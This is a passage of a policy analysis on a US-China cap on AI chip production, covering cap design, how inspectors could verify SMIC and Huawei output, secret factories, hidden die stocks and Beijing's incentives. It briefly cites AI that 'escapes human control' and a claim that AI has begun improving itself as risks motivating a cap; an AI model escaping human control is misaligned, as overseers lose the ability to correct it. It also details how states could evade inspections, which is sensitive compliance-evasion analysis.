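|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 0.51 H100e per chip | Make more 950s | No limit |
| HBM | 72 million gigabytes | Make 950PRs with ordinary memory | No limit |
| Total memory bandwidth | 2 million terabytes a second | Make 1.25 million 950PRs instead | about 630,000 |
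| 7-nanometre-class wafers for AI chips | 20,000 a year | Raise the yield from 35 to 70 per cent | about 500,000 |
| Total H100e | 250,000 | None by changing chips or yields | 250,000 |

A fixed wafer limit would allow more computing power each year, because engineers at a young factory normally learn to make fewer defective dies. Negotiators could reduce the allowance as yields improved, but only if SMIC disclosed its yields.

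A limit on total H100e is the best of the five, but it doesn't count memory bandwidth. If Huawei replaced 500,000 of the 950PR with the same number of 950DTs, its total H100e would stay the same, but those chips would have two and a half times the bandwidth. Huawei could then serve large models to many more users. A second limit on total bandwidth would prevent this, and the H100e limit would stop Huawei from getting around the bandwidth limit by making more 950PRs.

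Counting wafers would still be a useful check. At a 35 per cent yield, making 500,000 950DT chips should take about 20,000 wafers. If SMIC had used 40,000, its yield might have been poor, or half the working dies might be in storage. Inspectors could use this check only if they also counted the wafers that SMIC assigned to phone chips, because dies meant for storage could otherwise leave the factory labelled as phone chips. Beijing would have to let inspectors monitor phone chip production in order to keep it free of limits.

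## Whether Chinese compliance could be checked

Even a well-drafted cap would depend on outsiders being able to trust China's count. After signing, China could break the limits in three ways: by diverting output from a declared factory, by running an undeclared factory, or by finishing chips from hidden stocks of dies and memory. Each would require different checks. Hidden stocks could supply chips in the first months of a cap, while a secret factory begun on the first day would probably supply none for more than three years.

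Most research on verification concerns what AI chips are used for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and treats the making of new chips as one of the easier things to control. But it bases that judgment on the supply chain outside China, as do the notes on the If Anyone Builds It treaty. It also says that it does not model how the United States and China would check each other. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls control over the chip supply "easy" and includes SMIC among the factories that would admit auditors. It says something like this is already in place, but export controls put no American auditors on SMIC's production lines.

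### Inside a declared factory

Inspection is the method closest to being ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) warns that most of the methods it surveys need years of research, but rates the inspection of chip factories as highly feasible within a year, using human inspectors, cameras, employee interviews and inventory audits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers on-site inspection usable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Even inspectors who lived near a SMIC plant would need records and instruments to cover the hours when they weren't watching.

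| Method | What it would reveal at SMIC or CXMT | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of capacity | The buildings and wafer starts that the company admits to | Whatever the company left out |
| Resident inspectors and cameras | Lines running when they should be idle, and wafers leaving by unlisted routes | Which chip is on a wafer in a closed carrier |
| Wafer and mask records | How many wafers each design received | Altered entries, and masks kept off the books |
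| Satellite and power data | New buildings, and a closed plant that restarts | Whether a running line makes phone chips or Ascends |
| Tracking of machines and materials | Added machines, and more silicon or chemicals than the declared output needs | Supplies from Chinese firms that nobody monitors |
| Matching chips made to chips installed | Finished Ascends that never reached a declared data centre | Dies that nobody has packaged |

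Declarations are easy to falsify, but inspectors need them, because outside estimates are too far apart to serve as a baseline. The American government's figure for 2025 is 200,000 Ascends. The investment bank Jefferies expected SMIC to have nearly 50,000 advanced wafers a month that year, according to The National (2025). Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* reports, from research by CSIS, that this many wafers would be enough for 400,000 of the Ascend 910C a month at a yield of 20 per cent. Over a year that would be 24 times the American figure. Phone chips and the memory shortage account for much of the difference, but a quota based on either number would be badly wrong.

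Mask records would be the most useful documents at SMIC. A lithography machine can't print an Ascend chip without that chip's masks, so a log of which masks each machine loaded would show how many wafers went to each design. But SMIC would keep that log and could edit it.

Inspectors could check the log without seeing any circuit design. Ascend 950 dies are about three times the size of phone processors, so a low-resolution camera could distinguish their finished wafers. Huawei could get around this check by splitting its processor into phone-sized dies, but it would then have to join many more dies in each package.

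An understated yield would be harder to catch. Suppose Huawei had a quota of 500,000 Ascend 950s a year, which needs a million good dies. SMIC could report that 25 per cent of its dies worked when 35 per cent did. It would start about 28,600 wafers, fill the quota and keep 400,000 good dies recorded as scrap, enough for another 200,000 chips, or about 100,000 H100e. Inspectors could prevent this only by watching the electrical tests that sort good dies from bad ones and tracking the rejects until they were destroyed.

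Inspectors would also need to know which buildings make up a single factory. SemiAnalysis found that an overhead track carries wafers between two SMIC buildings, which work as one factory although American rules treat them as two and put only one on the Entity List. If a cap monitored only the listed building, SMIC could start a wafer there and finish it in the other.

Inspecting CXMT alone could similarly miss some HBM production. Inspectors there could count wafers as they passed through the machines that etch HBM's vertical channels. But Patel and colleagues report that the packaging firms JCET and Tongfu are building up their own capacity to make those channels in CXMT's wafers and stack the dies. Inspectors would therefore also have to follow the wafers to those firms to count the HBM finished there.

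Satellites and electricity meters would help most if a whole plant had to close. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests using both to confirm a shutdown. If a cap stopped only AI chips, SMIC's lines would keep making phone chips, and their power use would look much the same.

After packaging, inspectors would try to match each Ascend to a place in a declared data centre. Serial numbers alone would be weak evidence. Gregory Allen told the House science committee that smugglers who were warned of an inspection had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other servers. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would prove their identity and location with a secret key, which is harder to copy than a serial number unless someone extracts it. Huawei would design those chips, so foreign inspectors would have to examine the design and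 test random samples.

All of this resembles nuclear accounting, in which the International Atomic Energy Agency follows declared material through each facility and looks for losses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the chemical weapons inspectorate as a model instead, because it combines declarations, routine visits, short-notice inspections and reconciled records. The chemical model suits a halt, under which a single new Ascend would prove cheating. Under a rate limit, Ascends would be legal and inspectors would be looking for a surplus, so the nuclear model fits better.

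### How big a secret factory would need to be

Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a covert factory for frontier chips today, because such a plant would be too large and complex. Scher and Thiergart say building a secret chip supply chain "appears very difficult", and that whistleblower programmes might be enough to expose one. But a covert Chinese plant would only need to repeat what SMIC already does, not make frontier chips.

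The size the plant would need depends on its purpose. The table below covers two cases. In the smaller one, the plant makes 100,000 H100e a year, enough to break Scher and colleagues' limit on training runs within hours. In the larger, it makes a million, about what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce with Chinese HBM in 2028. The estimates assume a 35 per cent yield and no packaging losses. They also assume that a 7-nanometre-class line costs roughly $200 million per thousand wafers of monthly capacity and uses roughly 1.5 megawatt-hours per wafer.

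| | Smaller plant | Larger plant |
|---|---|---|
| Output (H100e a year) | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Wafers a month | 670 | 6,700 |
| Immersion lithography machines | 1 | 2 |
| Cost | over $130 million | about $1.3 billion |
| Power | over 1.4 megawatts | about 14 megawatts |
| Ordinary memory wafers a month, if the chips are 950PRs | 1,800 | 18,000 |

A new and isolated team would probably get a lower yield than SMIC. At a 10 per cent yield, the larger plant would need about 23,000 wafers a month, seven immersion machines and nearly 50 megawatts. The smaller plant's figures for cost and power are minimums, because even a tiny production line needs a clean room and at least one of each kind of machine.

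Huawei could feasibly hide even the $1.3 billion for the larger plant within its spending on chipmaking tools. Patel and colleagues estimate that the company spent $7.3 billion on these tools in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Electricity use wouldn't reveal the plant either, since many ordinary factories use 14 megawatts.

Memory would be a bigger obstacle. A million H100e a year would need about two-thirds of the HBM that Epoch AI expects CXMT to make in 2028, so a secret processor plant would also need a much larger secret memory plant. China could avoid this by making the 950PR, which probably uses ordinary memory. That memory would take 18,000 wafers a month, about 5 per cent of CXMT's capacity, and CXMT could record them as phone memory. The 950PR would be less useful for training large models, though.

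A secret factory would also need skilled staff, which IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* lists among the essentials of chip making, along with practical know-how, design software, machines and materials. The engineers who know how to run a 7-nanometre line without EUV mostly work for SMIC and Huawei, and inspectors could ask where some of them had gone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes interviews and whistleblower programmes as relatively simple to set up, but says the results depend on how many people are in on the secret, how loyal they are and how well they lie. Loyalty might be high in a project that Beijing presented as a matter of national survival, and a Chinese engineer who talked to foreigners would be taking a grave risk.

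The best protection against a secret plant is the time it would take to produce chips. If building and equipping the plant took two years and reaching tolerable yields took another, a project begun in January 2027 would start volume production in January 2030. Processing and packaging would take another eight months, SMIC's usual time, so the first large batch would arrive around September 2030. A secret plant would therefore not matter under a two-year cap, but it would be a serious worry under a ten-year one.

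Converting an existing clean room would save most of the first two years, so chips could arrive in the second half of 2028. Conversion is the more likely way to cheat, because China already has factories whose purpose is unclear. According to Wccftech, the CSIS research found that SiEn, Pensun and a Huawei plant in Dongguan had legally bought equipment that SMIC needed. SiEn and Pensun had told American suppliers that they would use the equipment only for chips less advanced than 14 nanometres. Patel and colleagues add that ASML's NXT:1980, an immersion machine still allowed into China in 2025, can make 7-nanometre-class chips.

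Beijing could declare a plant that makes AI chips as a maker of older chips, and satellite images would match the declaration. Inspectors would need a list of every immersion lithography machine in China, including those at factories that claim to make only older chips, and access to the wafers coming out.

### Dies and memory in storage

Huawei's purchases from TSMC, made through intermediaries despite American controls, are the best evidence of how a hidden stock could form. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei bought more than 2.9 million Ascend dies this way. Each 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for about 1.45 million chips, or 1.16 million H100e, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026.

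Outsiders can estimate how many dies Huawei has used. The 910Bs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's production estimates through 2026 contain about 2.4 million dies. If one chip in five failed in packaging, Huawei would have used about 3 million, and the TSMC dies alone would cover almost all of them.

That leaves the dies that SMIC made. Patel and colleagues expected it to make enough in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had the memory to finish. If SMIC made that many, Huawei could have around 2.5 million spare dies, or about 1 million H100e. If SMIC cut production when memory ran short, the stock could be close to zero. Nobody outside China seems to know which is closer to the truth.

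Satellites would not find these dies, because 2.5 million of them contain only about 1.3 cubic metres of silicon and a few dozen people could look after them. Patel and colleagues' account of the TSMC purchases shows that such a stock can grow for a long time before outsiders measure it.

Dies can't become working AI chips without memory, though, and a 910C needs eight stacks of HBM. If Epoch AI is right about Huawei's share of the foreign HBM stockpile, up to 2.6 million stacks may be outside Huawei, enough for about 325,000 chips, or 260,000 H100e. Unless China had more hidden HBM than that, most of its stored dies would be useful only if it left the agreement. It could then package them with its HBM right away, skipping months of production at SMIC. A cap that counted HBM closely would therefore limit the danger from dies that inspectors never found.

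Inspectors could also check whether China had accounted for the dies made by TSMC. TSMC's records should show how many it shipped and when, and opening a random sample of the 910Cs in Chinese data centres should show which company made their dies. If TSMC had made only half the dies in the sample, well over a million of its dies would still be missing, and Beijing would have to explain where they were.

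SMIC's production records would also not include finished chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Someone would have to find these chips where they are running.

Whether satellites can find a data centre depends on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100e, mainly by their cooling equipment. One automated classifier they cite found every site above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks like a hotel's or a hospital's. They don't rule out that a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could go undetected if its owner actively hid it.

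*Introducing Plan A* gives a more optimistic estimate, that investigators could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. It applies this figure first to all existing chips and later to China's. The missing 1.5 per cent of current stocks would be about 650,000 H100e of all chips, or about 54,000 H100e of China's. Loose dies would add to either number. The post argues that a secret project with a 1.5 per cent share would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

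### Whether sanctions taught Chinese firms to hide

American Affairs' *The Evolution of China's Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls*, written in late 2024, attributes much of the secrecy to American policy. It reports that in May 2024 China's semiconductor industry association warned insiders not to disclose technical information to the media or outside consultants. It cites supercomputers as a precedent, since Chinese institutions essentially stopped announcing new ones after Washington restricted exports for them in 2015.

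The sequence makes the argument plausible, and companies had a motive to keep quiet, since a published success could put a supplier on the Entity List. But Huawei has done more than keep quiet. Patel and colleagues describe a growing network of shell companies around its factories, and believe that Huawei was still getting networking chips and server processors from TSMC through such companies in 2025.

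If sanctions caused most of the secrecy, lifting them should make honest declarations easier. If Washington kept them during a cap, a truthful declaration would hurt the companies that made it. It would have to name the plants that hold restricted machines, and probably the intermediaries who bought them, and Washington could then cut off those intermediaries. Beijing would want a written promise that nobody would punish past purchases revealed in a declaration, and Congress would dislike giving one.

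Even with that promise, the shell companies and the people who know how to use them would remain. Inspectors should probably assume that Huawei could conceal purchases if Beijing wanted it to, and rely more on things they can count themselves, such as machines and wafers.

### What each side would be afraid to show

Inspectors in a SMIC plant would learn which foreign machines the plant could not run without, how many were broken and which Chinese replacements worked. American officials could use that information to tighten export controls. Saboteurs could use it to choose targets, and some Western strategists have openly proposed sabotaging rival AI projects. Chinese officials would have good reason to ask whether an inspector was also working for an intelligence agency.

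Each side has a real but different complaint about equal access. Americans fear theft, and Andrew Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China may want to steal AI models, the knowledge needed to train them and the chips they run on. TSMC's most advanced processes are also worth far more to SMIC than SMIC's are to TSMC, so Chinese inspectors would have more to learn from a visit than American ones. American intelligence, however, would have more to gain from seeing where China's factories are weak.

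Reciprocity is also awkward because Nvidia owns no factories that make its chips, so opening the company to inspectors would mostly mean sharing shipment records and customer names. Most of its chips are made in Taiwan, where the government would be very reluctant to admit inspectors sent by Beijing. Citizens of other countries could inspect the factories there under an international body, but Beijing would want to be confident that Washington hadn't recruited them.

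Governments could reduce these risks by limiting what inspectors see. Inspectors can count wafers, large dies and rejects without knowing the temperature or chemistry of any step. Baker and colleagues suggest using devices that both sides have vetted to check AI data centres without exposing models or code. Similar devices could count wafers at factory doors, but they wouldn't stop inspectors from getting information from employees.

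Inspectors would still need to see some trade secrets. Yields are among the most closely guarded numbers in the chip industry, but SMIC could hide 100,000 H100e a year by reporting a false one. TSMC would also be very reluctant to disclose its yields to China. Governments could limit the disclosure by keeping yields within a small team and having inspectors report only whether the dies, rejects and finished chips added up.

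### A trial before a treaty

Baker and colleagues call for pilot programmes and for exercises in which specialists try to defeat the checks. For chip production, the two governments could start by testing checks at one SMIC building that makes 7-nanometre-class chips, any building its wafers can reach, and a packaging plant that receives its dies. In return, the United States could open TSMC's Arizona plant to inspectors, which would avoid the question of Taiwan, and Nvidia could supply the matching shipment records. The trial would run for a year and put no limit on output, so taking part would not reduce either side's chip supply.

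Inspectors would try to account for every wafer from the start of production to an installed chip. A useful target would be an error below 5 per cent. On a quota of 250,000 H100e a year, 5 per cent is 12,500 H100e, about the size of the smallest data centre that satellites can reliably find. With an error of 20 per cent, China could hide 50,000 H100e a year without anyone being able to prove it.

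Each host would also test the inspectors by secretly removing some dies, after giving a sealed record to a neutral third party. A host that wanted weak checks could make these removals easy to spot, so Washington would learn more by having its own specialists try to steal dies from the Arizona plant under the same rules. Beijing could do the same at SMIC.

Hidden stocks should be checked separately and first, because they would matter soonest. China would declare how many TSMC-made dies Huawei still had, TSMC would provide its shipment records, and inspectors would open a sample of installed 910Cs. The dies are from an old generation, so Beijing would reveal little by declaring them honestly. If the declaration didn't match the sample, that would be a strong reason to doubt the rest of China's accounts.

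Short-notice visits would test for the most likely kind of undeclared production. Each government could name three sites in the other's country and have inspectors inside within a few days. Washington's obvious choices would be SiEn, Pensun and Huawei's Dongguan plant. Inspectors should be able to see whether the wafers coming off the lines carry large processor dies, but a plant with a few days' warning could stop production and remove the wafers. Inspectors would then have to check mask logs and look for machines that a factory making older designs has no reason to own. If Beijing offered SMIC's best-known line but refused all three visits, the trial would test only the factory where cheating was least likely.

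## What Beijing would gain and lose by joining

Checks on Chinese factories would be useful only if Beijing agreed to a cap, and it has reasons both to join and to refuse. A joint cap would stop a far larger rival from pulling further ahead. But if Western countries capped production alone, China would have a rare chance to catch up.

### What a joint cap would offer

Without a cap, Nvidia's lead is likely to grow for several years. Epoch AI expects the company to produce close to 100 million H100e a year by 2028, more than four times its 2026 output. Nvidia's best chip is already about seven times as powerful as Huawei's on paper, and Epoch AI expects that ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027. A cap that held Nvidia at its 2026 output would cut Western production by about 77 million H100e in 2028 alone. China now has about 3.6 million H100e in total, so Beijing couldn't narrow the gap nearly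 as much by building more factories.

China would also gain some protection from AI that escapes human control. Huawei makes less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, so most of the danger would come from data centres where Beijing has no say. Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that their countries should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). A treaty with inspectors would give him more influence over American AI than a hotline does.

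Beijing might also get relief from American export controls, which restrict China and give it nothing in return. But Washington tightened its rules on advanced chips and rented computing power on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chinese negotiators would want assurance that Washington wouldn't later reverse any relief.

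### What China would give up

The largest thing Beijing would lose by joining is the chance for Huawei to catch up while the cap kept Nvidia from growing. Huawei has no such chance if Nvidia keeps growing.

Joining would also leave China less secure against future embargoes. Washington has cut Chinese firms off from chips, memory and chipmaking machines in turn, so Beijing will hesitate to limit the industry it built in response. The industry now sells mostly to customers in China. Global Times reports that China accounted for 90.8 per cent of SMIC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

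Joining would also put at risk the money and prestige already committed to the industry. Huawei is leading a Beijing-backed campaign to sell Chinese AI technology abroad and is exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times. Morgan Stanley expects China's own market for AI computing to be worth up to 646 billion yuan (nearly $100 billion) by 2030. China's exports of all kinds of chips more than doubled in the first ten months of 2026, to $341 billion, though most were not AI chips and a narrow cap would not affect them. But a government that presents its chip industry as proof that American pressure has failed would find it awkward to close the industry's most celebrated production lines.

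### The H200 chips in Hong Kong

The best evidence of how Beijing weighs computing power against self-reliance is its treatment of Nvidia's H200, the most advanced AI chip Washington lets China buy.

After Washington cleared Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip, for export in July 2025, Beijing opened a security investigation that led to a de facto import ban, according to *China's AI ascent leaves Trump a stark choice* (Cao and Ji, 2026). Beijing also kept out the H200 after Trump allowed its sale that December. In April 2026 DeepSeek announced a switch to Huawei's chips, six days after Jensen Huang had called that prospect "a horrible outcome" for the United States.

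In July 2026 Beijing relented a little, telling companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some Nvidia H200s if they said how many they wanted and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Analysts quoted in Feng's *Game-changer?* (2026) said the aim was to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" and that Beijing still wanted self-sufficiency. Officials wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors.

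Few of the H200s reached mainland China. About 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong this autumn because Beijing hadn't approved large imports, and several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. At 1 H100e each, the stored chips had about two-thirds as much computing power as all the Ascends that Huawei will make in 2026, and would have raised the total in China by about a sixth. Chinese companies clearly wanted them. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier.

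Nvidia told investors on 17 November that it had stopped shipping the H200 and related chips to China, and gave no reason, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). It had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to Chinese customers in the previous quarter. On 20 November, Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to China's efforts to build its own chips.

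So Beijing accepted less computing power now to keep a market for Huawei. It gave up less than the figure of 600,000 chips suggests. Each company's American-licensed allowance is up to 100,000 chips, most of which must stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), so some companies may be using H200s in data centres abroad. Beijing may also have real security worries about American chips. Washington's terms were unattractive too, because the chips had to pass tests in the United States and carried a 25 per cent tariff, and shipments to China could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold to American customers. Beijing has not shut Nvidia out altogether, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of its less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards for over $35 billion.

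The episode still makes chips look like a poor incentive for China to accept a cap. Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps it dependent on American technology, while Amodei wrote in January that "we cannot get the Chinese 'addicted' to American chips" because they will build their own industry anyway (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US*, 2026). Beijing has behaved much as Amodei expected. He also warned that the sales would give China a big boost in the meantime, but chips don't provide that boost while they sit in storage.

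The episode also suggests that Beijing doesn't expect superintelligence soon. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) relays an argument by the former national security adviser Jake Sullivan and his co-author Tal Feldman that how tightly Washington should control chips depends on how near superintelligence is. By the same logic, a Chinese government that thought the decisive years had begun would take every H200 it could get. Brookings itself thought in February that AI progress had levelled off, but TC260, China's own standards committee, wrote in September that AI had begun to improve itself. The chips stayed in Hong Kong anyway, so the committee's view doesn't seem to have changed import policy. If Beijing suddenly let them all in, that would suggest its leaders had begun to take the committee's warning more seriously.

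### Four outcomes

Suppose each side can either halt AI chip production from the start of 2027 to the end of 2030 or keep expanding it. The table shows how many units of computing power Western companies would then have for each unit in China.

The figures start from the stocks estimated earlier, 43 million H100e in the West and 3.6 million in China, and use the same low and high paths for Huawei. Nvidia stands in for all Western producers. Without a halt, its output reaches 100 million H100e a year in 2028 and stays there, adding about 350 million over the four years. This is cautious, since Nvidia would probably keep growing. The figures don't account for chips wearing out or being smuggled into China.

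| Outcome | Western computing power per unit in China, end of 2030 | Beijing's ranking if it trusts its own AI | Beijing's ranking if it also fears its own AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the West halts | 4.4 (low path), 1.6 (high path) | 1st | 2nd |
| Both halt | 12 | 2nd | 1st |
| Neither halts | 40 (low path), 14 (high path) | 3rd | 3rd |
| Only China halts | about 109 | 4th | 4th |

If Beijing trusts its own AI, it does best to expand its AI capability regardless of what the West does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by racing even though both would be safer if neither did. In its model, a country's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures how much it minds the rival's strength. A country that pauses alone loses because defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of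 control over AI is a later one.

The two sides are too unequal for the standard version of that story to apply. If new chips stand in for capability, a joint halt gives each side a score of zero. On the low path, no agreement gives China a score of 6 million minus ψ times 350 million, where ψ is the weight a side gives its rival's chips. Beijing should therefore prefer a joint halt to no agreement if ψ is above about 0.02, or 0.07 on the high path, so even slight concern about Nvidia's chips would be enough. By the same calculation, Washington should prefer a joint halt only if ψ is above 57 on the low path or 15 on the high one. If relative power were all that mattered, China would ask for the agreement and the United States would refuse it, so an American president would have to fear AI itself to sign.

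The formula exaggerates the difference, because doubling a large stock of chips adds less capability than the number of added chips suggests. The ratios in the table are a better guide. On the low path, a joint halt keeps the gap at 12 to 1 when it would otherwise grow to 40 to 1. On the high path, the gap without an agreement is only 14 to 1, and smuggled chips would make it smaller still. China would then gain almost nothing from a joint halt and would lose its AI chip industry. Beijing therefore has less reason to sign the better it expects its memory makers to do.

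### When a joint halt becomes Beijing's first choice

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that it is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each side would rather stop if the other stops, but should race if the other races. It would then be stable for both to stop or for both to race, and the outcome would depend on what each government expects the other to do. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

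If the West has already halted, China's joining would prevent only the harm that its own new chips might do. A government that fears American AI but trusts its own would therefore prefer the West to halt alone. Beijing would prefer a joint halt only if p × L were greater than G, where p is how much China's new chips would add to the chance of a catastrophe, L is the harm of a catastrophe, and G is the value of catching up. If Beijing thought a catastrophe would be twenty times as bad as catching up would be good, p would have to be above 5 percentage points.

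Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao may well believe that. But the state security minister's list of AI risks concentrates on hostile uses and foreign products, which suggests that parts of the government don't. Even if Beijing were frightened, it would have little reason to halt alone, because on these figures China would make only 2 to 6 per cent of the world's new AI computing power if nobody halted.

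A good chance of detection could sustain a joint halt without that fear. Suppose Beijing measures the gap in factors of ten, and that if the West caught China breaking the halt, Western companies would resume production and leave everyone roughly where they would have been without an agreement. Full-scale expansion would then be worthwhile for Beijing only if the chance of a Western response were below about 45 per cent on the low path, or about 92 per cent on the high path. China could not hide expansion on that scale, so the doubt would be whether Western governments were willing to restart their factories.

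Cheating in secret would tempt Beijing much less. A hidden plant making 100,000 H100e a year for four years would narrow the gap only from 12:1 to about 11:1. On the low path, an 8 per cent chance of exposure would be enough to make the plant not worth the risk. On the high path it would take a 36 per cent chance, because Beijing would lose less if the agreement collapsed. These percentages are probably too low, since inspectors might find the plant only after its chips were in use. Even so, inspections wouldn't have to be nearly perfect to deter a small plant, though no inspections could deter China from leaving openly if it was ready to do so.

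### Possible terms, tested with numbers

A full halt is the hardest thing to ask of Beijing. The next table compares milder limits, using the same assumptions as before and holding Nvidia at its 2026 output of 23 million H100e a year.

| Terms from 2027 | Western computing power per unit in China, end of 2030 (low path) | High path |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 40 | 14 |
| Both frozen at 2026 output | 19 | 19 |
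| Huawei limited to a tenth of Nvidia's output | 15 | 14 |
| Equal ceiling at Nvidia's 2026 output | 14 | 5 |
| Both halt, for comparison | 12 | 12 |

**An equal ceiling** would be the easiest for Beijing to accept. It would treat both countries alike on paper but wouldn't restrict China's output this decade, because even on Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions Huawei would make at most 18 million H100e in 2030. On the low path, the ceiling wouldn't bind until about 2034 if Huawei's output kept tripling every two years. Nvidia would otherwise make about 100 million H100e in 2028 and would have to give up more than three-quarters of that. Washington would see this as a limit on the United States alone. China's only real concession in the early years would be to admit inspectors.

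**A freeze at current levels** would fix the ratio of Nvidia's new output to Huawei's at about 26 to 1. The gap in stocks would keep growing, from 12 to 1 now to about 19 to 1 in 2030. On the low path, China would still be better off than with no agreement, but on the high path it would be worse off. The baseline would also be a problem because much of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory. To avoid rewarding smuggling, an American negotiator might count only chips with Chinese memory. That would cut Huawei's baseline from 880,000 H100e to about 500,000 and raise the ratio to 46 to 1. Beijing would ask for a baseline from a later year.

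**A negotiated ratio** falls between these two. At ten to one, Huawei could make 2.3 million H100e a year, a limit it would reach in 2030 on the low path and in 2029 on the high one. Choosing the ratio would be difficult. A ratio based on economic size would be about 1.6 to 1 in America's favour, one based on current output would be 26 to 1, and one based on population would give China about four times the American quota. Each side could defend its preferred number as fair, so they would probably settle the ratio by comparing each offer with having no agreement. On Epoch AI's projections, Nvidia would make about 100 times as much as Huawei in 2028, and 6 to 33 times as much in 2030 if Nvidia's output stopped growing in the meantime. Almost any ratio a negotiator might propose would therefore look good to Beijing in 2028, but ten to one might look bad by 2030.

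**Room to grow before a freeze** is the concession developing countries usually ask for, but its value depends almost entirely on how long it lasts. A two-year grace period would give Beijing very little, because by its end Huawei would be making about 1 million H100e a year with Chinese memory, barely more than its total for 2026. After four years it might be making anywhere from 3 million to 18 million, a sixfold range that Washington would have to accept in advance. A production threshold would suit both governments better than a fixed period. China could, for example, expand freely until it reached 4 million H100e a year, whenever that happened. Inspectors would have to be there from the start, though, or Washington would not learn that China had passed the threshold until afterwards.

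The bargain people mention most often is chips or tools in exchange for limits. The H200 episode suggests that finished chips would be worth little to Beijing. Chipmaking tools would be worth more, but they would also leave China better able to break out of the limits. SMIC wouldn't need help expanding, because production under the ten-to-one limit would take only about 15,000 wafers a month at the yields assumed earlier, well below its estimated capacity of 45,000.

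Huawei lacks high-bandwidth memory, and China asked for it in the 2025 trade talks. To fill a quota of 2.3 million H100e with Ascend 950DTs, Huawei would need about 430 million gigabytes a year, which would cost over $6 billion at the $15 a gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes. Washington could let SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron sell China that much and no more. Memory is used up in making chips, unlike chipmaking machines, so suppliers could cut off China's supply if it broke the agreement. The number of stacks they sold would also help inspectors check Huawei's count. Beijing would have to tolerate some dependence on foreign suppliers, which it has avoided with the H200, and CXMT would object to the competition, but Chinese factories could keep working on their own memory.

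*The Manhattan Trap* argues that no realistic commitment can change a government's preferences once it believes its survival is at stake. Memory sales might persuade a government that regards AI as an industry, as Beijing mostly seems to, but they would be much less likely to persuade one that thought the winner of the AI race would rule the world.

**A release clause**, which would free everyone from the limits if one party broke out, would have no downside unless it was used. But it would protect the United States more than China. Nvidia, at its 2026 production rate, could match Huawei's next two years of output in under a month, and TSMC finishes AI chips much faster than SMIC does. If China broke out, the American response could overwhelm the breakout within a year, at least under a rate limit that kept TSMC's lines running. After a long halt, TSMC would first have to convert its lines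 back to AI chips.

If the United States broke the agreement, the clause would only free Beijing to make more chips, which it couldn't do fast enough to matter. A fairer version would free the toolmakers as well, so that ASML and Tokyo Electron could sell China anything it wanted. Both companies would probably support that. The clause would also need a margin for error. If inspectors' counts were off by 20 per cent, Huawei's output under a quota of 2.3 million H100e could be miscounted by 460,000, and without a margin that error could end the agreement.

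### What China did about ozone

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is an earlier limit on industrial production that China joined late, on easier terms, and later broke. The treaty phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which destroy the ozone layer. China joined in 1991, after the members had agreed to set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for replacing the chemicals. The fund's first budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if China and India joined.

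Developing countries could also delay their cuts by ten years if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person. They had to freeze their use of the main CFCs in 1999 at its 1995 to 1997 average and stop by 2010, while rich countries had to stop by 1996. Members could not trade the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

Several of the terms above have counterparts in that treaty. A ten-year delay would be much too long for AI chips, because even on the low path Huawei would pass Nvidia's 2026 output before the limits began. But the protocol tied the delay to an amount as well as a date, and that approach would work well for chips. A baseline taken from future years would be a poor fit, because it rewards a country for building factories quickly before the counting starts, and Chinese planners already want to build them.

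The Montreal Protocol had advantages that a cap on AI chips would lack. Manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs, or soon would, and no army depended on CFCs. Huawei has no harmless substitute for AI chips that it could make instead.

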